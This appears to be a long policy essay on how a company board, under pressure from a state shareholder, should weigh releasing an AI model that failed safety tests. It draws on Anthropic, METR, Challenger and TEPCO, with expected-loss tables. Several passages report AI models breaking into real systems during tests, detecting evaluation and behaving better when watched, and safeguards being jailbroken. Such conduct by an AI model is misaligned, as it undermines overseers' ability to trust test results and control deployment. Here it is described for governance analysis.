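OpenAI's history suggests that a board may find it hard to use its power to halt a release. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. As Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was reinstated within a week. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI's new chair,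 Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety. Delaying one model for eight weeks is a much smaller step than dismissing a founder, and Halvern's staff would probably accept it more easily if the board gave technical reasons openly.

Halvern's board could set up a committee by resolution this week, but a later majority could abolish it just as quickly, and the three state nominees need only two more votes to form one. Establishing the committee in the charter would be safer. No member should work for the ministry or take its instructions, since the state would least like the committee to use its power to halt a release.

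To make AI companies safer, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, suggested giving government-appointed directors one or a few board seats, so that regulators would have better information and some voice. They also warned that in a military race over AI, "governments may become the most dangerous actors of all". At Halvern, the government has three seats and is using them to argue for speed.

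Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors. Under the structure described in its October filing, its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them, while ordinary shareholders, including a Gulf sovereign fund, cannot. The trust would influence a particular release mainly through those directors. The arrangement works only if the seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant and the chief executive could break a tie. The three directors the trust had chosen could therefore have lost a vote to the other three.

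Later that month the trust added a member, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the company's listing to put increasing pressure on the structure. The listing went ahead in November, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The company now has many new shareholders, who could see the share price fall on the day its directors announce a delay.

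Whatever structure a company has, the head of safety needs to be able to speak to directors without the chief executive present. For banks, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advises removing a chief risk officer only with the board's prior approval, and generally disclosing the removal. If Halvern adopted the same rule, a chief executive who wanted to please the ministry could not quietly replace the head of safety in week two.

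Junior staff may know things that the head of safety does not, or does not want to pass on. California's law already requires large developers to give some of them an anonymous channel, but it is of little use if they are afraid to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and the company dropped the terms after they became public. Halvern's directors should read its exit agreements as well as its whistleblowing policy.

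### What outside evaluators add

An outside evaluation can reveal problems that insiders have missed, sometimes while staff are still preparing for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The search found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, staff noticed a set that the search had skipped, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

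In September Amodei announced that Anthropic would give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An auditor with such ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

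These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but a board needs only a second opinion from people whose pay does not depend on the launch. Halvern could answer most of Gyges' objections by having the safety committee hire the evaluator and letting only that committee end the contract.

The evaluator should also start work well before any launch is in dispute. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a later progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at release, at least for risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A board that gets such an assessment twice a year will more easily see whether a failed test is unusual.

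### The limits of internal evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is probably more candid than what most boards see. It is 186 pages long, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in the classifiers, or filters, meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons.

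In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

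The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their effort "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. METR got much more access for a second review in November.

A director who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. If the risk is low because a model can't yet do much harm, that reassurance may not apply to the next, more capable model. If the monitoring looks weaker to people who have seen the withheld examples, directors should ask to see what was left out of their own summary.

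It also helps to ask separately whether a conclusion is true and whether the evidence supports it. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the November review, agreed that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

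Models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. In March, METR (2026) warned that this could have weakened some of Anthropic's results, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests.

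Most of these problems are reasons to doubt a clean result, but not a failed one. Halvern's testers have 12 examples of attack code that the model should have refused to write. Better monitoring might find more, but it would not invalidate those 12. The directors should therefore be more suspicious of a report that finds nothing than of one that finds something, although a board with a launch date tends to feel the opposite.

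### Questions to put to the finding

A failed test can mislead, so the state's nominees are entitled to question the safety team about it. The directors should first ask what the team tested. The result may look worse than it should if the testers used an early version of the model or switched off filters that will run in the released product. Someone should also have run any attack code the model wrote, because code can look dangerous and not work.

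The safeguards failed in 12 of 600 attempts, or 2%, but a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Halvern can lower this by banning users who make suspicious requests, so the directors should ask how many attempts a user gets before being banned.

The 2% average may also hide a trick that works every time. Perhaps the testers tried dozens of tricks, and all 12 successes came from one that they used exactly 12 times. Once somebody posted that trick online, the 2% figure would no longer be a good guide to how often attempts succeed.

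Small tests that find no failures deserve the same care. If none of 300 independent attempts triggers a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts.

The directors then need to know how bad the harm could be and whether Halvern could reverse it. Halvern can withdraw the model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, but if Halvern publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy permanently. Even a quick withdrawal won't undo the theft of a hospital's records. The team should also say whether criminals can already get the same help from other models, because if they can, a delay at Halvern would prevent less harm.

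The safety team has asked for eight weeks and should explain how it would use them. A good answer names the fix, the success rate the team hopes to reach, and a date by which it will know whether the fix is working. "We need more time to be comfortable" may be honest, but it is a much weaker answer. Perhaps two weeks of work would stop the one trick that matters, and the other six weeks are for problems that nobody has found yet.

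Finally, the chair should find out who disagrees. People tend to agree with whoever speaks first, especially if it is the chief executive, so it is better to collect short written opinions before the meeting from the safety team, the head of product and at least one tester who did the work. If the ministry has its own experts, the board can ask for their opinions too.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

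On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the freezing weather forecast would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, letting hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

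NASA's managers objected. One asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. The engineers had seen damage on the coldest flight but also on one at 75°F, and they could not say at what temperature the seals would fail. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. During the break, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died.

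Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally, those who wanted to launch had to show it was safe. Nobody announced the change, and some of those on the call may not have noticed it. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know the call had taken place.

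The engineers had better evidence than they realised. They discussed the flights with damaged seals, and those showed no clear pattern. The commission later looked at every flight and found damaged seals on three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above and on all four launched at 63°F or below. Halvern's directors should likewise ask for the tests the model passed along with those it failed, because a pattern may appear only when they see both.

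The burden of proof could shift at Halvern in the same way if a nominee asked the safety team to show that criminals will use the model against a hospital. Nobody could prove that. Halvern's published framework puts the burden on those who want to release the model, and the board should not shift it by asking the safety team for such proof.

Demanding proof that a release carries no risk would be just as unreasonable. No shuttle would have flown and no AI model would be released under that standard. A framework should set a standard between these two extremes.

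### TEPCO and the tsunami estimate

Judges may disagree about what directors should have done about an uncertain warning, even with years to consider it. In 2002 a Japanese government body estimated a roughly 20% chance of a major tsunami-causing earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the trench off the country's north-eastern coast. In 2008 a subsidiary of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which was not yet under state control, used this estimate to calculate that waves of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea.

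Some experts doubted the estimate because there was no record of such an earthquake on that stretch of the trench. That July, Sakae Muto, a senior executive in charge of nuclear power, decided to have a society of civil engineers study the question before TEPCO built any defences. The study was unfinished when the tsunami of March 11, 2011 flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then about $95 billion. The court considered the government's estimate reliable enough that they had to act. It accepted that they could ask for a further study, but not that they could leave the plant unprotected in the meantime. Watertight doors on the important buildings and rooms might have prevented the disaster, and TEPCO would have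 had time to install them.

The Tokyo High Court reversed this ruling in June 2025, so the four owed nothing. It held that the estimate was not firm enough for the executives to have foreseen such a tsunami, or to justify measures as drastic as shutting down the reactors until the defences were ready. Three months earlier, in a criminal case with a higher standard of proof, Japan's Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of Muto and another executive. The shareholders in the civil case appealed to the Supreme Court.

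The two courts disagreed about the estimate, but they also considered different precautions. A 20% chance of an earthquake somewhere along a very long trench may not justify closing a nuclear plant, but it could easily justify installing watertight doors. A director who thinks a warning is too uncertain should specify which precautions it is too uncertain to justify.

In Delaware, a shareholder suing directors in Muto's position would probably have to show bad faith. Asking experts for a study is hardly bad faith, unless the directors did it to avoid learning the answer.

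Halvern's finding is firmer than TEPCO's in one respect, because Halvern's testers have broken the safeguards, whereas TEPCO's wave had only been predicted. It is still uncertain how many criminals will break them too and how much damage they will cause. The ministry may propose, as a compromise, that Halvern release the model now and commission an outside review of the finding. That would repeat Muto's decision by exposing the public to the risk during the review. If the directors want further study, the evaluators can do it in the eight weeks before release.

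## Weighing release against delay

If Halvern's directors believe the safety finding after questioning it, and their lawyers have ruled out every unlawful option, the board can still either release the model now or hold it for eight weeks. The state, the other shareholders and the public all have something to lose from that choice, and each has a better case than the others tend to admit.

### The state's claim

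A minister can argue that voters elected the government, not Halvern's board, to decide how much risk the country should run. The government may know of threats that it can't describe to nine directors without exposing its sources. If a hostile country is about to finish a similar model, an eight-week delay could do more harm than any criminal would, and no safety team has the job of measuring the risks of waiting.

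The US government has made much the same argument to its own forces. In a January memo, the Department of War (2026) called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not found in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that he listed testing and evaluation among the barriers the department would now treat as "operational risks".

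Hegseth was writing about how the military adopts AI, not about when a company should sell a model to the public, and he did not estimate either risk. But his 30-day target shows how a company's launch date can affect the military. If the 30 days start at public release, an eight-week delay at Halvern also delays the army's access by eight weeks.

The other shareholders can reply that voters elected the government to pass laws and raise taxes, which spread the cost of a national policy across the country. When a ministry carries out the policy through a company's board instead, no legislature debates it, and the other investors bear 60% of whatever it costs the company. Kahan and Rock asked why citizens who can't agree on a solution as voters should expect to do better as shareholders, a question Laster (2024) quoted with approval in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Kahan and Rock had private investors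 in mind, but the question is even harder for a government to answer because it can turn to a legislature.

A government also represents only its own voters. If Halvern sells its model worldwide, many of the hospitals and banks at risk are in countries whose people had no say in choosing the minister.

Directors can't weigh secret intelligence they haven't seen, but they would be foolish to dismiss it for that reason. The government could give two or three directors security clearance and brief them, or have a senior official sign an unclassified summary. The board should also ask the agencies that supplied the intelligence what they know about criminals who are waiting for a model like this one. If the briefing covers the foreign rival in detail and has nothing on the criminals, the directors are probably hearing only the case for faster release.

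McDonnell and Rozenshtein, writing about companies, accept that one developer's caution does little good if its competitors "plow ahead at breakneck speed". The same is true of countries, and this is the best reason to doubt that a delay at Halvern would make anyone safer. But how much an eight-week delay matters depends on the size of the lead. A country that is six months ahead would still be about four months ahead afterward. Public release is also an odd way to protect a lead, because the rival country's hackers could open an account on the first day and exploit the failed safeguards. The state could get most of the military advantage from a separate contract for its own army.

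### What the other shareholders and the public can say

Halvern's other investors put their money into an AI developer and did not agree to pay for defence policy, but governments do ask investors to pay for policy. Kahan and Rock (2010), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, describe the period after the 2008 financial crisis, when the US Treasury owned 60% of General Motors, 77.9% of the insurer AIG and 26% of Citigroup. Members of Congress pressed General Motors not to close dealerships, and Citigroup and other banks faced continual pressure to lend more to small businesses. These may have been good policies, but private shareholders bore part of the cost. Kahan and Rock also point out that a Treasury official's casual advice to a chief executive carries a different weight when the government holds 30 to 80% of the shares, and the state holds 40% of Halvern.

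Company law normally protects investors from a controlling shareholder who wants something other than a valuable company. In their second article titled *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, Kahan and Rock (2011) concluded that most of this protection disappears when the controlling shareholder is the US government, and that federal law provides little to replace it.

The state can answer that the other shareholders chose to buy. Its 40% stake was public, and the share price presumably reflected both the help and the interference that investors expected from the state. This is partly fair, but an investor who expected some pressure over jobs or factory sites may not have expected pressure to release a model that had failed a safety test.

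The public has agreed to even less. A patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker has no shares in Halvern, no vote and probably no contract with it. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality. Courts can often correct it by making the company pay for its victims' losses. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what their shares are worth. If the harm is more than the company can pay for, somebody else bears the rest.

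A minister might reply that the government's job is to protect the public, and that it has accepted this risk on their behalf. McDonnell and Rozenshtein call the state a "plausible candidate" to represent the public inside an AI company, with reservations. It would be hard to fault a minister who had read the safety finding, weighed it against the foreign threat and defended the conclusion in public. The claim to speak for the patients is much weaker if the minister telephones the chair and won't put the request in writing.

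### What an ordinary company's directors may consider

Delaware's fullest discussion of harm to outsiders is in the *McRitchie* case. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that Meta's directors should have to consider the harm its products did to the wider economy, because most of its investors also owned shares in many other companies and could lose more on those than they gained from Meta. He pointed out in his complaint that Meta had highlighted $5 billion of spending on safety but had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

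Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of everything else in their portfolios. An index fund that holds shares in both Halvern and a hospital chain therefore can't require Halvern's directors to protect its hospital shares.

Directors may still consider the hospital. Laster wrote that directors "can and should" consider effects on society when they judge what will make the company more valuable in the long run, because a company whose actions make it a "pariah" won't create lasting value. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor, found this reason for considering society too narrow. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), he agreed that no court can force a board to count harm to outsiders, but argued that a board may choose to avoid such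 harm and that the business judgment rule protects the choice.

The two views would seldom lead to different results at Halvern. A board that waits eight weeks can easily connect the delay to long-term value, since banks may not buy security software from a company whose last model helped someone rob a bank. A court would accept that reason from informed, unconflicted directors, but it would also accept their decision to release. An ordinary company's board therefore has a lot of freedom, and the public cannot control how the board uses it.

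Laster argues that legislatures should regulate such harm because company law is "the wrong tool for the job". Strine long held the same view but has moved closer to the reformers since leaving the bench. In 2021 he argued that corporate power had weakened the political process that was supposed to protect everyone else. Halvern's case raises a further doubt about relying on legislation, because the government that would have to write the rules is also the shareholder asking for faster deployment.

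A company can settle the question in its charter. Laster offered sample wording, including a clause that would bar a company from businesses that profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. OpenAI's charter bars its directors, when they make decisions about safety, from considering shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest" besides the mission, according to the company's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's attorney general had also wanted the safety mission to come first, according to Delaware News (2025). The words "any other interest" could matter a great deal if a government became a shareholder, because OpenAI's directors could consider a ministry's wish to stay ahead of a rival only if it bore on the mission.

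### Public benefit corporations

If Halvern were a public benefit corporation, section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* would require its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people "materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the public benefit named in the charter. Section 362 requires the same balance of the company and defines public benefit broadly enough to include reducing harm. The hospital's patients would count as people materially affected, whatever benefit the charter names. Citizens whom an earlier release would make safer might count too, which would give the state a proper way to argue for speed.

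The statute assigns no weights to the three interests. Under section 365(b), a director meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". At Halvern, both release and delay would probably meet this low standard. But a nominee who votes as the ministry instructs is not disinterested and would lose this protection. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. The usual charter clause can therefore protect that director from paying damages.

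Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Section 365(b) gives outsiders no claim on the directors just because the decision affects them, so the hospital would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. Section 367 requires the shareholders who sue to hold together at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Halvern is listed and worth $10 billion, so investors who hold $2 million of its shares, or 0.02%, could sue.

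In an unlisted public benefit corporation, the 2% threshold for suing favours large holders, including states. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes the proposal for stakes of 5%. A government with that stake could sue on its own, perhaps arguing that the board had given too little weight to national security. It would probably lose, because the board has a low bar to meet, but a small investor who thought the board had released too early couldn't bring the opposite claim unless other shareholders joined to reach 2%.

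Section 366 requires the company to tell its shareholders at least every two years what goals it set for the public benefit, how it measured progress and how well it did. If Halvern measured success in its last statement by whether safeguards withstood skilled testers, the directors would have to explain this release in the next one.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form achieves little by itself, because a company can treat the public as a "mere pretext" and the statute won't do much to stop it. They are right about enforcement, but the form is more useful to a director who already wants to wait when a powerful shareholder demands faster deployment. That director can count a hospital's loss as a reason to wait without having to show that it would eventually hurt Halvern.

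### The calculation

Suppose delay would cost Halvern $40 million a week in lost profit, or $320 million over eight weeks. A disaster caused by misuse of the model would do $20 billion of harm, including shareholders' losses. The safety team puts the chance of one at 3% if Halvern releases the model now and 0.5% if it waits for the fix. Shareholders can lose at most the company's $10 billion value, and the table is based on the assumption that a disaster would wipe it out.

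| | Everyone's losses count | Only shareholders' losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a disaster | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss if released now (3%) | $600 million | $300 million |
| Expected loss after the fix (0.5%) | $100 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss that delay averts | $500 million | $250 million |
| Cost of delay | $320 million | $320 million |
| Net result of delay | Gain of $180 million | Loss of $70 million |

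So the answer depends on whose losses count. The directors can agree on every fact and still disagree about the release.

The break-even point is the smallest reduction in risk that makes delay worthwhile:

break-even reduction = cost of delay ÷ loss in a disaster

If everyone's losses count, the break-even reduction in risk is $320 million ÷ $20 billion, or 1.6 percentage points. If only shareholders' losses count, it is $320 million ÷ $10 billion, or 3.2 points. The safety team expects a reduction of 2.5 points, which falls between the two.

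On these figures, releasing now, as the minister wants, is worth $70 million to shareholders, with $28 million going to the state and $42 million to the others. Investors who own only Halvern shares should therefore want the early release too, even if they don't care about the foreign rival.

Investors with broad portfolios might do better with the delay. Suppose they own the same proportion of other companies as of Halvern. They would come out ahead if a disaster cost those other companies more than $2.8 billion, because 2.5% of $12.8 billion is $320 million. They would also recover some of Halvern's lost profit through their shares in its competitors. McRitchie wanted directors to have to make this calculation, but Laster held that they don't have to.

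The directors of an ordinary company who want to wait need to find another $70 million of benefit to shareholders, which may not be difficult. The table leaves out lesser scandals, and it would be enough if the fix also made one that would cost Halvern $1 billion 7 percentage points less likely. Some customers will also buy the model eight weeks later, so part of the $320 million may not be lost.

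Delay averts $250 million of expected loss to outsiders and leaves shareholders $70 million worse off. The directors of a public benefit corporation should therefore wait if they think a dollar of harm to outsiders matters at least 28% as much as a dollar of loss to shareholders ($70 million ÷ $250 million). A director could give outsiders less weight than that, but would have to explain why.

### What the state would have to justify

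If the state claims to speak for the public, it has to count the public's losses. Delay is then better by $180 million, so the state needs to show that releasing now would bring a strategic gain worth more than that, or about $22.5 million for each week of delay. If it counts only shareholders' losses, it doesn't need to show a strategic gain, but it is then arguing as an investor and can't also claim to represent voters.

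The $180 million shouldn't include the extra profit from an early launch, which is already in the table. It shouldn't include anything the army could get through its own contract or a release limited to a few vetted users either, because those gains don't depend on a public launch. The state should also subtract whatever the rival's hackers would gain from using the model.

The state can fairly add other benefits to its side. The table includes the harm that the model might do to outsiders but not the good, such as helping a bank avoid a theft by finding its weaknesses eight weeks sooner. But some of Halvern's lost profit would go to competitors, so that part would not be a loss to society. If competitors picked up $80 million of it, the cost of delay would fall to $240 million and the state would have to show a gain of more than $260 million.

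A state that counts only harm to its own people would need a smaller strategic gain to justify early release. Suppose $5 billion of the harm would fall on people abroad, while all of Halvern's shareholders live at home. Delay would then avert $375 million of expected domestic harm, and a strategic gain of just over $55 million would make early release worthwhile for the country. The foreign victims would have good reason to object, and Halvern's directors don't have to ignore harm abroad just because the ministry does.

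The ministry can't prove how much early release is worth to national security, but the board can ask how the ministry would use the model in the first eight weeks and what it would pay for the head start. The board could also ask the government to promise to cover any compensation to outsiders that Halvern couldn't pay. Releasing now instead of later would raise the expected cost of that promise by $250 million. If the government refuses because of the expense, it is asking victims to bear losses that it won't cover itself.

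Even a convincing answer has limited legal force in an ordinary company. The directors may consider a strategic gain if it would help Halvern, for example by winning it contracts, but they can't treat the state's gain as a gain for all the shareholders.

### Changing the figures

Each row below changes one assumption and shows how much better or worse delay becomes than immediate release.

| Assumption | Everyone's losses count | Only shareholders' losses count |
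|---|---|---|
| Original figures | +$180 million | −$70 million |
| Half the lost profit comes back later | +$340 million | +$90 million |
| The chance of disaster is 1% if released now | −$220 million | −$270 million |
| The chance of disaster is 5% if released now | +$580 million | +$130 million |
| The fix leaves a 1.5% chance | −$20 million | −$170 million |
| A disaster does $5 billion of harm, all of which Halvern pays for | −$195 million | −$195 million |
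| A disaster does $100 billion of harm | +$2.18 billion | −$70 million |
| Two weeks' work reduces the chance to 1%, and Halvern then releases | +$320 million | +$120 million |

Modest changes in the probabilities reverse the result, so directors should distrust anyone who presents the original figures as decisive. The two columns match when Halvern can pay for all the harm and differ enormously when it can't. Shareholders lose everything in a $20 billion disaster, so a $100 billion disaster is no worse for them. A board that counts only their losses gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes, which is the strongest practical argument for counting outsiders too.

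Based on the last row, "now or in eight weeks" may be the wrong choice to put to the board. If two weeks of work removes most of the risk, the other six weeks cost $240 million and avert only $100 million of expected harm, even counting everyone's losses. The safety team may have good reasons for wanting all eight weeks, but it should have to justify the last six separately.

### Ranges and the value of waiting

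The 3% chance of disaster is a judgment, because no one has a record of past releases from which to calculate it, and people's judgments tend to vary with their jobs. After the loss of Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. In Halvern's case, a nominee who wants the model released can just as easily estimate 1%, and an anxious tester can estimate 5%.

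The directors would do better to ask several people for a range for the reduction in risk and compare the ranges with the break-even points. If every range lies above 3.2 percentage points, delay is better on either count, and the board needn't argue about the exact figure. If every range lies below 1.6 points, the safety team can't justify the delay on either count. If a range straddles a break-even point, the directors can't settle the matter from the estimates alone.

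Directors should also be careful about using the most likely figure from a range. Suppose the team thinks there is an 80% chance that the fix would reduce the risk by 1 point and a 20% chance that it would reduce it by 10. The most likely reduction is 1 point, which favours release, but the average is 2.8 points, which favours delay if everyone's losses count.

A mistaken delay is also usually easier for Halvern to correct than a mistaken release. A board that waits can change its mind the next day and lose only a day's profit, while withdrawing a released model may not undo the harm. Some losses from delay do last. A customer who signs a five-year contract with a competitor is gone for five years, and a state might say the same about a military lead. But these losses would have to be large to match the harm that a release could cause.

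Waiting is also valuable because the board can learn more about the risk. Suppose the 3% is an average of two equally likely possibilities. Either criminals can easily repeat what the testers did, and the chance of disaster is 5.5%, or they can't, and it is 0.5%. Two weeks of outside testing would show which is true while the safety team continued working on the fix. Halvern would then release the model at once if the risk was low, or wait the remaining six weeks if it was high. The table adds the cost of delay to the expected loss from a disaster, so lower figures are better.

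| Plan | Everyone's losses count | Only shareholders' losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $600 million | $300 million |
| Wait eight weeks whatever happens | $420 million | $370 million |
| Test for two weeks, then decide | $300 million | $250 million |

Testing first is the best plan in both columns, so directors who disagree about whose losses count could still agree to wait two weeks. The example assumes the tests give the right answer. If they can't distinguish the two cases, the board will have spent $80 million and learned nothing. Before testing starts, the board should therefore ask the evaluators which results would change the decision.

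## Choosing a response and recording it

Halvern's board has at least seven possible answers and can combine several of them, so it does not have to choose between the minister's date and the safety team's eight weeks.

| Response | What it protects | What it risks | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | The early profit and the state's goodwill | Misuse of the model, and a claim that the directors acted for the state | Further checks show that the finding was wrong or minor |
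| Release with added safeguards | Most of the early profit | The new safeguards may also fail, or may block honest users | Skilled testers have already attacked the new safeguards without success |
| Staged release | The public, while defenders get a head start | Leaks, and quarrels over who gets access | The model is useful for defence, and Halvern can vet and monitor the users |
| Access for the state alone | The state's military aims | Theft from the state, or misuse by it | The state has an urgent, specific use and accepts limits |
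| A short delay with a fixed test | The public, and the board's freedom to act on new evidence | Lost profit and an unclear result | The safety team can name a fix and a result that would settle the matter |
| A request for a formal written direction | A clear record of who decided | The state may issue one | An official hints at a legal power |
| Refusal | The public and the company's published commitments | Retaliation | The release would be unlawful, or no fix is in sight |

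A flat refusal is seldom the right response to a dispute about timing. If the board won't tell the minister what would change its mind, the minister may conclude that the only way to get faster deployment is to replace the directors.

Asking for a written direction can expose a bluff, but a written order may explain very little. Anthropic received the export control order against its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company shut off both models for every customer and published its disagreement the same day. That order restricted access, but a board can also comply with a valid order to speed up while publishing its disagreement.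 In its letter to the ministry, Halvern should ask for the evidence behind the direction as well as the legal power to issue it.

Fable also shows the drawbacks of added safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Many users complained that these safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic accepted a further drawback for customers by keeping their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Halvern could block nearly all security work for ordinary users, but banks would then have less reason to buy the model. Halvern's testers would also have to attack the new filter as hard as they attacked the old one.

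### Staged release in practice

In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to a few vetted users and widens access as it confirms that the safeguards work. Anthropic began one in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage.

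Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that by late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, faster than people could fix them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched only 75, partly because many of the reports were recent. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A head start therefore helps only defenders who have the staff to use it, so Halvern should ask about staffing before it picks its first users.

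The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. In June, after working with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made access conditional on meeting the company's security requirements.

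Outsiders can gain access to a model even when its release is restricted. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from another company. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

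Each new organisation that uses the model adds to this risk. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a developer needs to be able to detect and cut off an intruder as well as vet users.

Google moved much faster with Gemini 4 Carbon. On October 28 it announced the model for a selection of cyber defenders, whose feedback it would use to refine the safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets the terms for such partners. Google checks their backgrounds. They may give the security model only to their own security teams, must track each employee's use, and may not share or resell access.

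*Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that on November 10, 13 days after the announcement, Google opened Carbon to businesses, developers who pay, and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month. It does not report what the first users found. Google's previous model, Argon, produced a clearer result. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the security firm Wiz used Argon in August, almost two months before the general release, to find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites.

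Google promised wider access to Carbon "as soon as possible" but gave no date. That may be enough for a company with patient owners, but Halvern should name the test that ends its first stage. Otherwise, the ministry will keep asking whether the stage is over.

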